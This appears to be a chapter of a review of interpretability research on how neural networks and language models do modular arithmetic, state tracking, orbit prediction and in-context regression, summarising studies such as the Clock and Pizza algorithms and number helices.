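In grokking, test accuracy jumps suddenly, but the network's algorithm changes gradually. Nanda and colleagues tracked this change with two measures. They deleted every frequency except the key ones to test how well the rotation circuit works by itself, and deleted only the key frequencies to test how well the network does without that circuit. Both measures changed smoothly well before the jump. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the rotation circuit while the memorised answers were still in place. Finally *weight decay*, a setting that keeps shrinking all the weights, removed the memorised part.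 Test accuracy jumped during this last phase, after the rotation circuit had formed. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty on large weights did not grok.

Long training on modular addition moves a network from memorising to generalising, whereas in the regression tasks of the previous section it could move a network from the generalising predictor to the memorising one. A likely reason is that the memorising predictor had the lower loss on the regression training tasks, while in modular addition both solutions fit the training pairs and the weight penalty favours the generalising one.

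The penalty doesn't explain why the network settled on frequencies 14 and 35 rather than, say, 15 and 36. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how such choices arise in networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output waves prevails because it grows exponentially faster than the others. The main proofs use a simplified activation function, but in experiments with 512 neurons of the usual kind, trained to add modulo 23, each neuron also ended up with a single frequency. The starting weights could therefore be used to largely predict which frequency each neuron would learn. This prediction is more detailed than any in the previous section, but the choice of frequency doesn't affect the network's answers.

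### The Pizza

The Clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and attention can do this. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input and could not do the multiplication. The network still learned to add perfectly, this time modulo 59, by a method they call the *Pizza* algorithm.

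The Pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but averages the two points. For August and six months, the average of (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0) is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is February again. An MLP layer can approximate the doubling with absolute values, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The layer's usual units replace negative numbers with zero, which makes absolute values easy to compute. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by listing the layer's outputs for every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) analyzes the layer's internal computation and explains the doubling as a form of numerical integration.

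Averaging has a cost. December and a shift of six months are opposite points on the circle, so their average is the centre, which has no direction. In general, the Pizza score for an answer is

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

and the first factor, which the Clock lacks, shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite points. Networks make up for this by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. A Pizza network that kept only one of its circles got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles still got every sum right.

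Zhong and colleagues used these differences to classify trained networks automatically and to look for a rule that predicts which algorithm a network learns. They mixed fixed and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks with a small share of learned attention learned the Pizza, and those with a large share learned the Clock. The boundary was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a larger share to learn the Clock. They suggest that a network uses whichever component is stronger, and that extra width strengthens the MLP layer more than it strengthens attention.

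But the boundary describes only a minority of the networks. Zhong and colleagues plotted it for networks that placed numbers on circles, and by their strict criterion, 34% of the one-layer transformers did so. The shares for two, three and four layers were 10%, 12% and 6%. Other networks placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves and could still add. So the toy evidence alone gave little reason to expect a pure Clock in a deep network.

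McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, think this variety is more superficial than it looks. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. The number 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 or by 4, and February, month 2, is the only month whose number does the same. A prime such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the networks use groups of nearby answers instead of remainders. A neuron tuned to one frequency responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its circle. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other groups, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. According to McCracken and colleagues, Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs all use versions of this procedure, in networks of up to four layers.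 Their theory also implies that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough, and the number of frequencies in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve.

McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. Their description predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will learn, but not which sums it will get wrong when a researcher deletes all the circles but one. After that deletion, a Pizza fails on pairs of inputs that are nearly opposite on the remaining circle, whereas a Clock's accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the inputs are. An abstract description like theirs is more likely to hold in a language model than a specific one like the Clock or the Pizza, but it is less useful for predicting what the model will do.

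### Number helices

Language models mostly have to do ordinary addition, not modular addition. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave an early sign that these models also use Fourier features. They found that a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, depended on these features to add, and they had preliminary evidence for larger models.

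In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) then made a fuller claim about three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. When adding two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They describe the models' representation of a number as a *helix*, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle of period 10. The line and the longest circle help distinguish such numbers, for example 12 and 92.

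Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the activations for that number with the fitted helix for the right one. The fitted helix has only nine components, but inserting it had most of the effect of inserting the model's full activations for the right number. It also had more effect than the nine leading components of a standard statistical compression. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. This is good causal evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition. On some other tasks, such as integer division, the helix did worse than the statistical compression, so GPT-J's representation of numbers must contain more than the helix.

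The evidence about the mechanism is less complete. In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring the two helices to the final token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the total, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Some of GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this mechanism. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, an error that leaves the positions on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 unchanged.

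Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that builds the helix for the total. They suppose that the MLP layers use the same trigonometric identities as the toy network. The Clock and the Pizza differ at this step, so finding a helix for each input and for the total doesn't establish which algorithm the model uses, if either. The helix for the total also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses modified algorithms.

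### Heuristics and lookup tables

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied largely the same models and concluded instead that a language model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", with no single procedure running from the inputs to the output. Each of many neurons responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raises the scores of the answers that fit it. The right answer gets the highest score because many such neurons add to it.

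Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a third arrangement. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel pathways. One estimates the total roughly, and the other uses a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one. A model's explanation of its own reasoning can therefore differ from the mechanism that produced the answer.

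These accounts agree more about how models represent numbers than about how they compute with them. A number's last digit is its position on the circle of period 10, and its rough size is its position on the line or the longest circle. Nikankin and colleagues would count a neuron that responds to totals ending in 5 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would count it as reading from the helix.

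The three accounts differ on how the model turns the inputs into a total. The Clock uses one formula for every pair of digits, a lookup table has a separate entry for each pair, and a bag of heuristics may never compute the total as such. All three could give the same answers. Even rotating the model's representation of the 7 in 7 + 5 to the position of an 8 wouldn't distinguish the Clock from a table, since the table also has an entry for 8 + 5. Rotating it only halfway might, because the Clock should then give a point midway between the answers to 7 + 5 and 8 + 5, while a table has no entry for 7½.

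### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does not answer "What month is six months after August?" by rotating 180° around a twelve-month circle, the method expected from the toy mechanism. Months had looked like the ideal case for that mechanism, because the task is modular and earlier work had shown that language models represent months and weekdays on circles.

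The model's mistakes already suggested that it might not be rotating a dial. The researchers numbered the months from 1 to 12 and asked about shifts of up to 24 months. The model was always right when the month and the shift added up to 12 or less, but it was right only 55% of the time when they added up to more. A dial has no beginning or end, so if the model were rotating one, four months after November should be no harder to work out than four months after January.

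To find where the model computes the answer, Feucht and colleagues used *distributed alignment search*, a kind of patching that first learns which directions to patch. With the model's weights frozen, training looks for a few directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, that carry one ingredient of the question, such as the month. The researchers then replace only that part of the activation:

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o),$$

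where $h_o$ comes from the original prompt and $h_c$ from another one. Suppose the original asks for two months after April and the other prompt asks for six months after October. If the chosen directions carry the month and nothing else, the patched model should answer with two months after October, which is December.

For the task with months, eight directions were enough. At the final token, just before the MLP in layer 18 of the model's 32 layers, patching the month gave the expected answer in 93% of test cases, and patching the shift did so in 97%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for patching the month was about 80 percentage points lower, and directions carrying the answer became available instead. The researchers searched separately for each task and found a similar pattern for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain sums, which suggested a shared mechanism. For plain sums,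 the two inputs were harder to patch separately, and doing so succeeded a little over 60% of the time.

If the model computed the answer by rotating around a circular representation of the months, probes should have found the answer on that circle around layer 18. Probes found the circle of months at the position of the word "August", but at the final token, where the model combines the two inputs, they found no circle of answer months until layers 22 to 25. Because probes can miss things, the researchers relied on patching between tasks.

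They first patched from plain sums into questions about months. If the model treats months as numbers, inserting the result of 6 + 8 into any months question should produce February. At layer 18, this worked about as reliably as the model answers months questions without a patch. For weekdays and hours, the same kind of patch worked at least 40% of the time.

The reverse patch separates the two hypotheses more clearly. When Feucht and colleagues patched from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model answered 14. If it had added the months modulo 12, its result at this stage would have been 2, for February. Such patches gave the expected total more than 60% of the time, counting some answers that were exactly 100 too large, and they never made the model answer with a month. Totals of 9 and 21 remained distinct even though both lead to September. Even for months questions that the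 model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, 63% of the patches produced the right total (30 in this example). The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month, which explains why it had difficulty beyond December.

The model still appears to add using circles, but with decimal periods. On a circle of period 10, one unit is 36°. August, as month 8, is at 288°, and six is at 216°. The angles add up to 504°, which is equivalent to 144°, the position of every number that ends in 4. On a circle of period 20, the total is at 252°, the position of numbers such as 14 and 34. Several circles together can identify 14, and later layers map 14 to February.

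To test whether these circles matter, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums. The probes reliably found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The researchers then used the same directions to steer the model on questions about months, which were not in the probes' training data. For "four months after March", the total is 7 and the answer is July. Setting the circles to their positions for 6 should change the answer to June, and such steering generally shifted answers to the intended targets. However, it required a strength of 10, which places each point ten times as far from the centre of its circle as normal. The researchers think the features alone may not fully override later computation. Steering at that strength shows that the directions can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute without intervention.

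The researchers also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in layer 18. Deleting these neurons reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other MLP neurons in that layer instead left accuracy at 86%. By the same criterion, 16 of the 28 were important for months and 15 for weekdays. The neurons form groups, and each group computes the total on a circle of one period. For example, two neurons handle odd and even totals, and deleting them moved some of the model's probability from the right month to its neighbours.

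For weekdays, the patches fit the expected pattern only if Monday counts as 5, while steering works best if Saturday counts as 0. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for either result. They also didn't study how the model gets from 14 to February, or how it answers questions that count backwards. They warn that the mechanism may not exist outside Llama-3.1-8B.

That warning looks justified. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) reports a similar search in Gemma4-12B-it, a newer open model with 12 billion parameters. Juan and colleagues found 22 directions that control the model's answers to sums, then kept only the 11 that best matched Fourier features. Those 11 recovered 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in the equivalent test on Llama-3.1-8B. Tokenization could affect this result, because Gemma produces numbers one digit at a time while Llama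 has a single token for each number up to 999. So could the choice to intervene in layer 43 of 48, close to the output. Still, the importance of Fourier features varies among language models, and all the models in these studies are far smaller than frontier models.

### How far the toy results transferred

Of the findings from toy networks, the representation of numbers transferred best to language models. Small networks led researchers to look for sines and cosines of numbers in language models, and they found them in several, with good causal evidence in at least two. The periods depend on the random starting weights in the toy networks, but in language models they follow decimal notation and different models share them, as Fu and colleagues (2026) also document in *Convergent Evolution*.

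The evidence on mechanisms is mixed. Adding on circles fits the evidence from GPT-J and from layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, but nobody has shown that either model uses the Clock's trigonometric identities. The prediction that a model with a circle of months will add months by rotating it was wrong for Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike the choice between the Clock and the Pizza, this mistake affects predictions about behaviour, because someone who expected rotation would not have expected the model to get so many questions wrong when the sum goes past December.

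No one has tested the selection rule in a language model, although one observation hints that it may apply. Zhong and colleagues found that small networks tended to use whichever operation their architecture made easy. Llama's MLP layers are *gated*, meaning each neuron multiplies two signals. In about 17 of the 28 addition neurons on the cyclic tasks, one signal carries the month, weekday or hour and the other carries the shift, so gating provides the multiplication that attention provided in the toy networks. But this evidence comes from one model, examined after training, and none of the 28 neurons splits the inputs this way on plain sums. Testing the rule properly would require pretraining the same model with and without gates. None of these studies made a numerical forecast for a language model in advance.

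The prediction plausibly failed because a network trained only on modular addition has no other skill to draw on, while Llama was presumably trained on many ordinary sums during pretraining. Once it can do those, it only needs to convert the result at the end to answer a question about months. The candidate algorithms in pretraining therefore include ones that reuse mechanisms the model needs for other tasks. A list of candidates based on the toy task would have included the Clock and the Pizza, both with a period of 12, but not the method that Llama uses.

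## From automata to state tracking in language models

Following a chess game, a computer program or a story requires repeatedly updating a record of the current situation, but a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to do this. Several algorithms get around this limit, and researchers have studied which of them training selects, first in small networks and then in pretrained language models that they trained further on the same tasks. Because this work includes new training runs, it tests premise 2 in a way the arithmetic studies couldn't.

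### Switches and swaps

A *finite automaton* is a device with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. If $q_{t-1}$ is the current state and $\sigma_t$ is the next input, the rule $\delta$ gives the new state:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

*State tracking* means working out the current state from the starting state and the inputs so far.

A light switch is an automaton with two states, on and off, and two inputs, "flip" and "leave". If the switch is off at the start, the input sequence "flip, leave, flip, flip" makes it on, on, off and then on. Computer scientists call the task of finding the final state *parity*, because that state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even.

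Tracking the order of a few objects as they are shuffled is harder. Suppose A, B and C lie in a row. A front swap exchanges the first two objects, and a back swap exchanges the last two. A front swap followed by a back swap turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. The same swaps in the opposite order give ACB and then CAB, so counting the swaps of each kind isn't enough to determine the final order. Each rearrangement is a *permutation*. Three objects have 6 possible orders, and five have 120.

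The obvious method is to update the order after every move. Eight moves then take eight updates, and each update needs the result of the one before. A twelve-layer transformer that made one update per layer could track at most twelve moves.

Parity has an easy parallel shortcut, which is to count all the flips at once and check whether the count is odd. For permutations, a network can combine the moves before applying them to any objects. For example, the moves might be front, back, back, front, front, back, front, back. In the first round, the network combines neighbouring moves into four pairs. Front-then-back sends the first object to the end, and back-then-front brings the last object to the front, so the pairs are "first to end", "last to front", "first to end" and "first to end". In the second round, the first two cancel out, and the other two combine into "last to front". The third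 round combines "no change" with "last to front", so ABC becomes CAB.

Combining the eight swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until one move remains, gives the same answer as making the swaps one at a time, but takes only three rounds. Doubling the number of moves adds one round, so a hundred moves take seven. Each intermediate result is a combined move rather than an order of the objects, so a network can reach the final answer without working out where every object was halfway through.

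### Shortcuts to automata

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the input length. Such a shortcut can be correct on every input, unlike the positional shortcut in the earlier copying task.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton by combining its transitions in pairs, using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Many automata need even fewer layers. The proof of this uses the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, which breaks an automaton into simple parts, roughly as factorisation breaks up a whole number. For a large class of automata, called solvable, the parts are modular counters and memory cells that an input can overwrite. A single transformer layer can handle either kind of part, so the depth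 depends on the number of states and not on the length of the input. Shuffling three objects is in this class. Shuffling five is outside it, and no fixed depth is enough at reasonable width and precision unless two classes of circuits that most theorists believe to be different turn out to be the same.

These proofs show what a transformer can represent. To find out what it learns, Liu and colleagues trained networks similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 automata. Each input had 100 steps, so no network had enough layers to use a separate one for each step. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. These results show that training can find a shortcut, but not how often it does. Training was unstable, and some networks became less accurate with further training.

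The experiments provide less evidence about which shortcuts the networks found. In one task, a walker moves along a corridor with a wall at each end, and a two-layer solution locates the walker's most recent contact with a wall. Some attention heads in trained networks seemed to pick out those contacts. But the researchers call this a preliminary exploration and don't claim that the networks generally follow the constructions in the proofs.

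The networks often failed out of distribution. In the parity task, each training input was a flip with probability one half, so fewer than one in a million 100-input sequences would have more than 75 flips. A network that counts the flips has to learn separately that 80 is even and 81 is odd, but such counts almost never occur in training. As expected, accuracy fell on sequences with unusual numbers of flips. It also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position labels during training helped somewhat, and training on related tasks can also extend the range.

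Recurrent networks, which store a state and update it at every input, made no errors in the same tests. A transformer could match them if it wrote down the state after each input and its attention favoured recent tokens. Under those conditions, it learned to update the state step by step. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, could use the same method, so the limits of a single pass through the layers aren't necessarily limits on what these models can do.

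Liu and colleagues also tried revealing the correct state at only some positions in the five-object task. As the labels became sparser, transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution, while recurrent networks were unaffected. Ordinary text also mentions where everything is only occasionally, which is one reason to doubt that pretraining would produce the same shortcuts.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

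In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to track the order of three or five objects as they were shuffled. Most of their experiments start from Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters that was pretrained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on 900,000 sequences of 100 moves, and it had to give the order of the objects after every move.

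The models learned one of two algorithms. The *associative algorithm* is the pairwise combination described above. The *parity-associative algorithm* first works out whether the final order is even or odd. A permutation is even if it can be made with an even number of swaps, and odd otherwise. The network can find the parity of the final order by counting the odd moves, as with the light switch. All eight moves in the example above are swaps, so the result is even and must be ABC, BCA or CAB. The network then uses pairwise combination to decide among the remaining orders (three for three objects, 60 for five).

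To tell the algorithms apart, Li and colleagues made pairs of sequences that differed only in their first move. They ran the model on the altered sequence and, at one layer, patched in activations from the original for every position up to some point. They then measured how far the patch restored the original answer:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{altered}}}.$$

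LD is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered one. The score is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the original answer.

In the eight-move example, pairwise combination carries the effect of the first move to position 2 after one round, position 4 after two, and position 8 after three. The patch therefore has to cover twice as many positions with each layer, whereas step-by-step updating would require only one more. With a fully parallel method, the effects of all the moves would reach the last position after a fixed number of layers.

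With the parity-associative algorithm, the required length doubles at each layer if the two sequences have the same parity. If their parities differ, the wrong parity reaches the last position in the early layers, so patching the earlier positions restores only part of the answer, and the model tends to give an order with the wrong parity.

Probes also distinguished the two groups of models. In both groups, the deeper the layer, the longer the sequences for which a probe could read off the final order. But another probe could read off the parity of the whole sequence from an early layer in parity-associative models, and only at the last layer or not at all in associative models. Only parity-associative models had attention heads that attended mainly to odd moves.

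The two signatures always agreed on which group a model belonged to. The researchers found no sign of step-by-step updating or of a fully parallel method, even for three objects, where one is possible in theory. They caution that the signatures are necessary but not sufficient, so a model could match them and still differ in detail from the idealised algorithm. The second stage of the parity-associative algorithm also seems brittle.

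The choice of algorithm affects behaviour. Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to roughly the training length, and then their accuracy fell quickly. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did, and they began to get the order and its parity wrong at the same length. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at some lengths where they often got the order wrong.

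### What decides which one a model learns

Li and colleagues then retrained models under different conditions. They used two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and varied the model's size, its starting weights and the order of the training data. Size made little difference. Architecture and earlier training mattered most:

| Training before the shuffling task | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | About half of each | Mostly parity-associative |
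| Ordinary text | About half of each | Mostly associative |
| Artificial documents grouped by topic | Associative | Associative |
| Predicting parity alone | Parity-associative | Parity-associative |

The artificial documents used the same six symbols as the three-object task, but models only had to predict the next symbol, not track any shuffling. When the symbols were completely random, training on them did not affect which algorithm the models learned. Training on parity first moved even Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text from the associative algorithm to the parity-associative one. Training on short sequences first, which the researchers expected to favour the associative algorithm, had no obvious effect.

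So a selection rule from small networks can carry over to a pretrained model, at least in part. The same two algorithms appeared with and without pretraining, and the researchers could push models towards either. But the effect of pretraining on ordinary text depended on the architecture. It favoured the associative algorithm in Pythia but not in GPT-2, so generalising from Pythia alone would have led to the wrong prediction for GPT-2.

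For some models, changing only the order of the training data could change the outcome, so the researchers couldn't predict the result of a single GPT-2 run before it began. But they could usually classify a model after 10,000 training steps, less than a tenth of a full run, because parity-associative models first learned the parity of whole sequences and only later the exact order, while associative models learned both together. The sorting study had left open whether such early prediction was possible.

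These experiments don't show how a language model follows events in ordinary text. The models trained on 900,000 artificial sequences for up to twenty passes, which is plenty of training to build a new mechanism. Li and colleagues explicitly leave open whether models use either algorithm for situations described in natural language.

### Boxes in plain English

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, open models with about 2, 13 and 70 billion parameters, without training them further. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, describes changes such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2, and ends with an unfinished sentence about the contents of one box.

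Most of the detailed evidence comes from CodeLlama-13B. If the model updated each object's location as it read, its activations at the end of the prompt should show where every object was. Probes for the location of each object mentioned in the prompt were less than 30% accurate, against about 12% for guessing. But probes for whether an object was in the box the prompt asked about were almost 90% accurate, against 50% for guessing. The model seems to work out the contents of a box only once the prompt asks about it. The probes also didn't find earlier contents in earlier layers, which they should have if the model applied the changes one after another.

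These linear probes could miss information stored in a more complicated form. But on the evidence so far, the model gathers the relevant mentions in parallel at the last token, rather than updating step by step or combining neighbouring changes in pairs.

When the prompt puts an object into a box, attention heads find the right mention and copy the object from it. When the prompt removes an object, the model instead marks it with what Tang and colleagues call a "remove tag", which makes the object a less likely answer for every box, including boxes the removal didn't involve. Erasing this tag from the activations at the object's name brought the object back into the answer, but a similar intervention at the box number did not.

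In the original test set, each object appears in only one box, so removing it everywhere gives the same answers as removing it from that box alone. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt for which these two rules differ, as the two kinds of addition do for 7 + 5, and measured how often an object that should have been in the box was missing from the answer:

| Prompt | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
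|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0 when it is in Box 3, then ask about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0 when Box 3 also has a pill, then ask about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, put it in Box 0, then ask about Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Whether the first kind of prompt produces an error is debatable, since a reader might assume that the instruction named the wrong box and that the hat is gone. The other two kinds produce clear errors. In both models, erasing the tag corrected about three quarters of the failures with two pills, but it corrected only 24% of CodeLlama's failures with the peach. The peach prompts also require the model to track which change came last.

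Here, knowing the mechanism made it possible to predict mistakes that the usual test had missed, though the prediction for the peach hardly applied to the larger model.

Tang and colleagues suspect that these models learned something so different from the shuffling algorithms because the prompts name the objects. In a shuffle, "swap the first two" doesn't name the objects that move, so the answer depends on everything that came before. In the box prompts, a model can locate the watch by looking up the last change that names it. As with the months, ordinary text allows an easier solution that the toy task rules out. A fairer comparison would use prompts such as "swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 2", which name no objects.

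More formal tests suggest that pretrained models don't have the shuffling algorithms readily available. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models on automaton tasks in six formats and counted each model's best result. The models still did worse than is theoretically possible, and worse than models trained directly on the tasks. Their scores depended strongly on the format. Frontier reasoning models, which had to produce the final state themselves, also did poorly on long sequences in the harder tasks. These are behavioural results, so they don't show which algorithm any of the models used.

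### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict a sequence well without representing the state that generated it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an *inductive-bias probe*, which examines how the model generalises from a few new examples rather than reading its activations.

Take a corridor with five cells and a walker who starts in cell 1. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end in cell 2. The researchers assign each cell a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences, and look at its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with many different random labellings. A model that tracks the cell should give the two sequences above the same label every time, even if it has seen only one of them. If $\phi(x)$ is the true state after sequence $x$ and $\hat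 m_D(x)$ is the model's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the two scores are

$$\Pr[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')]$$

and

$$1-\Pr[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')].$$

The first measures whether the model treats identical states alike, and the second whether it tells different states apart. On both, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A transformer that always made legal moves in the five-cell corridor scored only 0.48 and 0.68, while a recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92.

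The best-known result comes from Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$ under Newton's law, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them.

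The force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a short formula to summarise them and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple model that had access to the true state.

A network can accurately predict a planet's positions without computing the force given by Newton's law of gravity. A planet orbiting a much heavier sun follows an ellipse, so the network can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, roughly as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

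A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass when the sun is far heavier, so the model couldn't have inferred one of the quantities in the law, which arguably made the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the model two of the true force values for each test system. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the results were still poor.

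The format of the data may be a bigger problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn et al., 2026) points out that the original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. The trained model had learned only a rough map of space, which makes it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force.

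They trained small transformers on continuous coordinates instead, adding noise to the inputs to make the predictions more stable. What the models represented depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. This looks like another selection rule, in which context length favours one solution over the other.

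I don't think this refutes the original result. The new simulations kept the sun's mass fixed, and the evidence comes from probes, without interventions or the fine-tuning test. Given two past positions, the next is roughly a straight-line continuation plus a correction proportional to the force, so a model that predicts well has to compute something close to the force. But the study shows that the original failure may depend on the tokens and the context length, and needn't apply to every transformer trained on orbits.

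A model can also score low on the inductive-bias probe despite having learned something about the state. Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to models trained on Othello, a board game in which the true state is the position of all the discs. The pretrained transformer scored no better than an untrained one. Yet when they fine-tuned both to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was 96% accurate and the untrained one 75%.

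Part of the explanation may be that pretraining rewarded only predicting the next move. The models tended to confuse boards that allowed the same legal moves, which they hadn't needed to tell apart. The probe can compare a model only with a state that the researchers specify, so a low score alone doesn't show what the model uses instead.

The same study includes a small test of three leading models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers couldn't fine-tune them, so they put the examples in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the formulas that summarised them was Newton's law. The models could certainly have stated the law, which is in any physics textbook, but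 they failed to apply it to unlabelled numbers. This differs from the orbit model's failure, because that model's training data never mentioned the law.

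## From in-context regression to in-context learning in language models

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model will probably answer "slow". The prompt doesn't contain the word "opposite", so the model has to infer the task from two examples. In-context regression is a toy version of this skill, and it led several groups to propose that transformers learn from a prompt by *gradient descent*, the usual method for training neural networks. Gradient descent measures the error of the current weights and moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. On this hypothesis, the transformer's own weights stay fixed while its layers fit a much smaller model, such as a single slope, to the examples in the prompt.

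### One gradient step inside a layer

Suppose a prompt gives the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for $y$ at $x = 3$. Gradient descent starts from some slope $w_0$ and changes it to

$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta\sum_i (w_0x_i - y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step gives a slope of 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the prediction at $x = 3$ is 3. The next two steps give slopes of 1.5 and 1.75, which approach the true slope of 2 and the right answer, 6.

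An attention head can carry out the first of these steps. The head gives each earlier token a *key* and a *value*, and the current token a *query*. It compares the query with every key, and the results determine how much each value contributes to the output. In *linear attention*, a simplified form, the weight on a value is just the product of the query and the key. If the keys are the $x$'s, the values are the $y$'s and the query is the new $x$, the head can output

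$$\eta\sum_i (x_{\text{new}}\,x_i)\,y_i = \Big(\eta\sum_i x_i y_i\Big)\,x_{\text{new}} = w_1 x_{\text{new}}.$$

In the example, the weights are 3 and 6, so the head adds 3 × 2 and 6 × 4, multiplies the total by 0.1 and outputs 3. One step of gradient descent gives the same output.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, wrote down weights that make a linear attention layer perform one step of gradient descent. They then trained such a layer on regression from scratch. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step, even on inputs outside the training range, where the errors of both grew quickly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that one gradient step is the best solution to the regression task that a single layer of this kind can implement.

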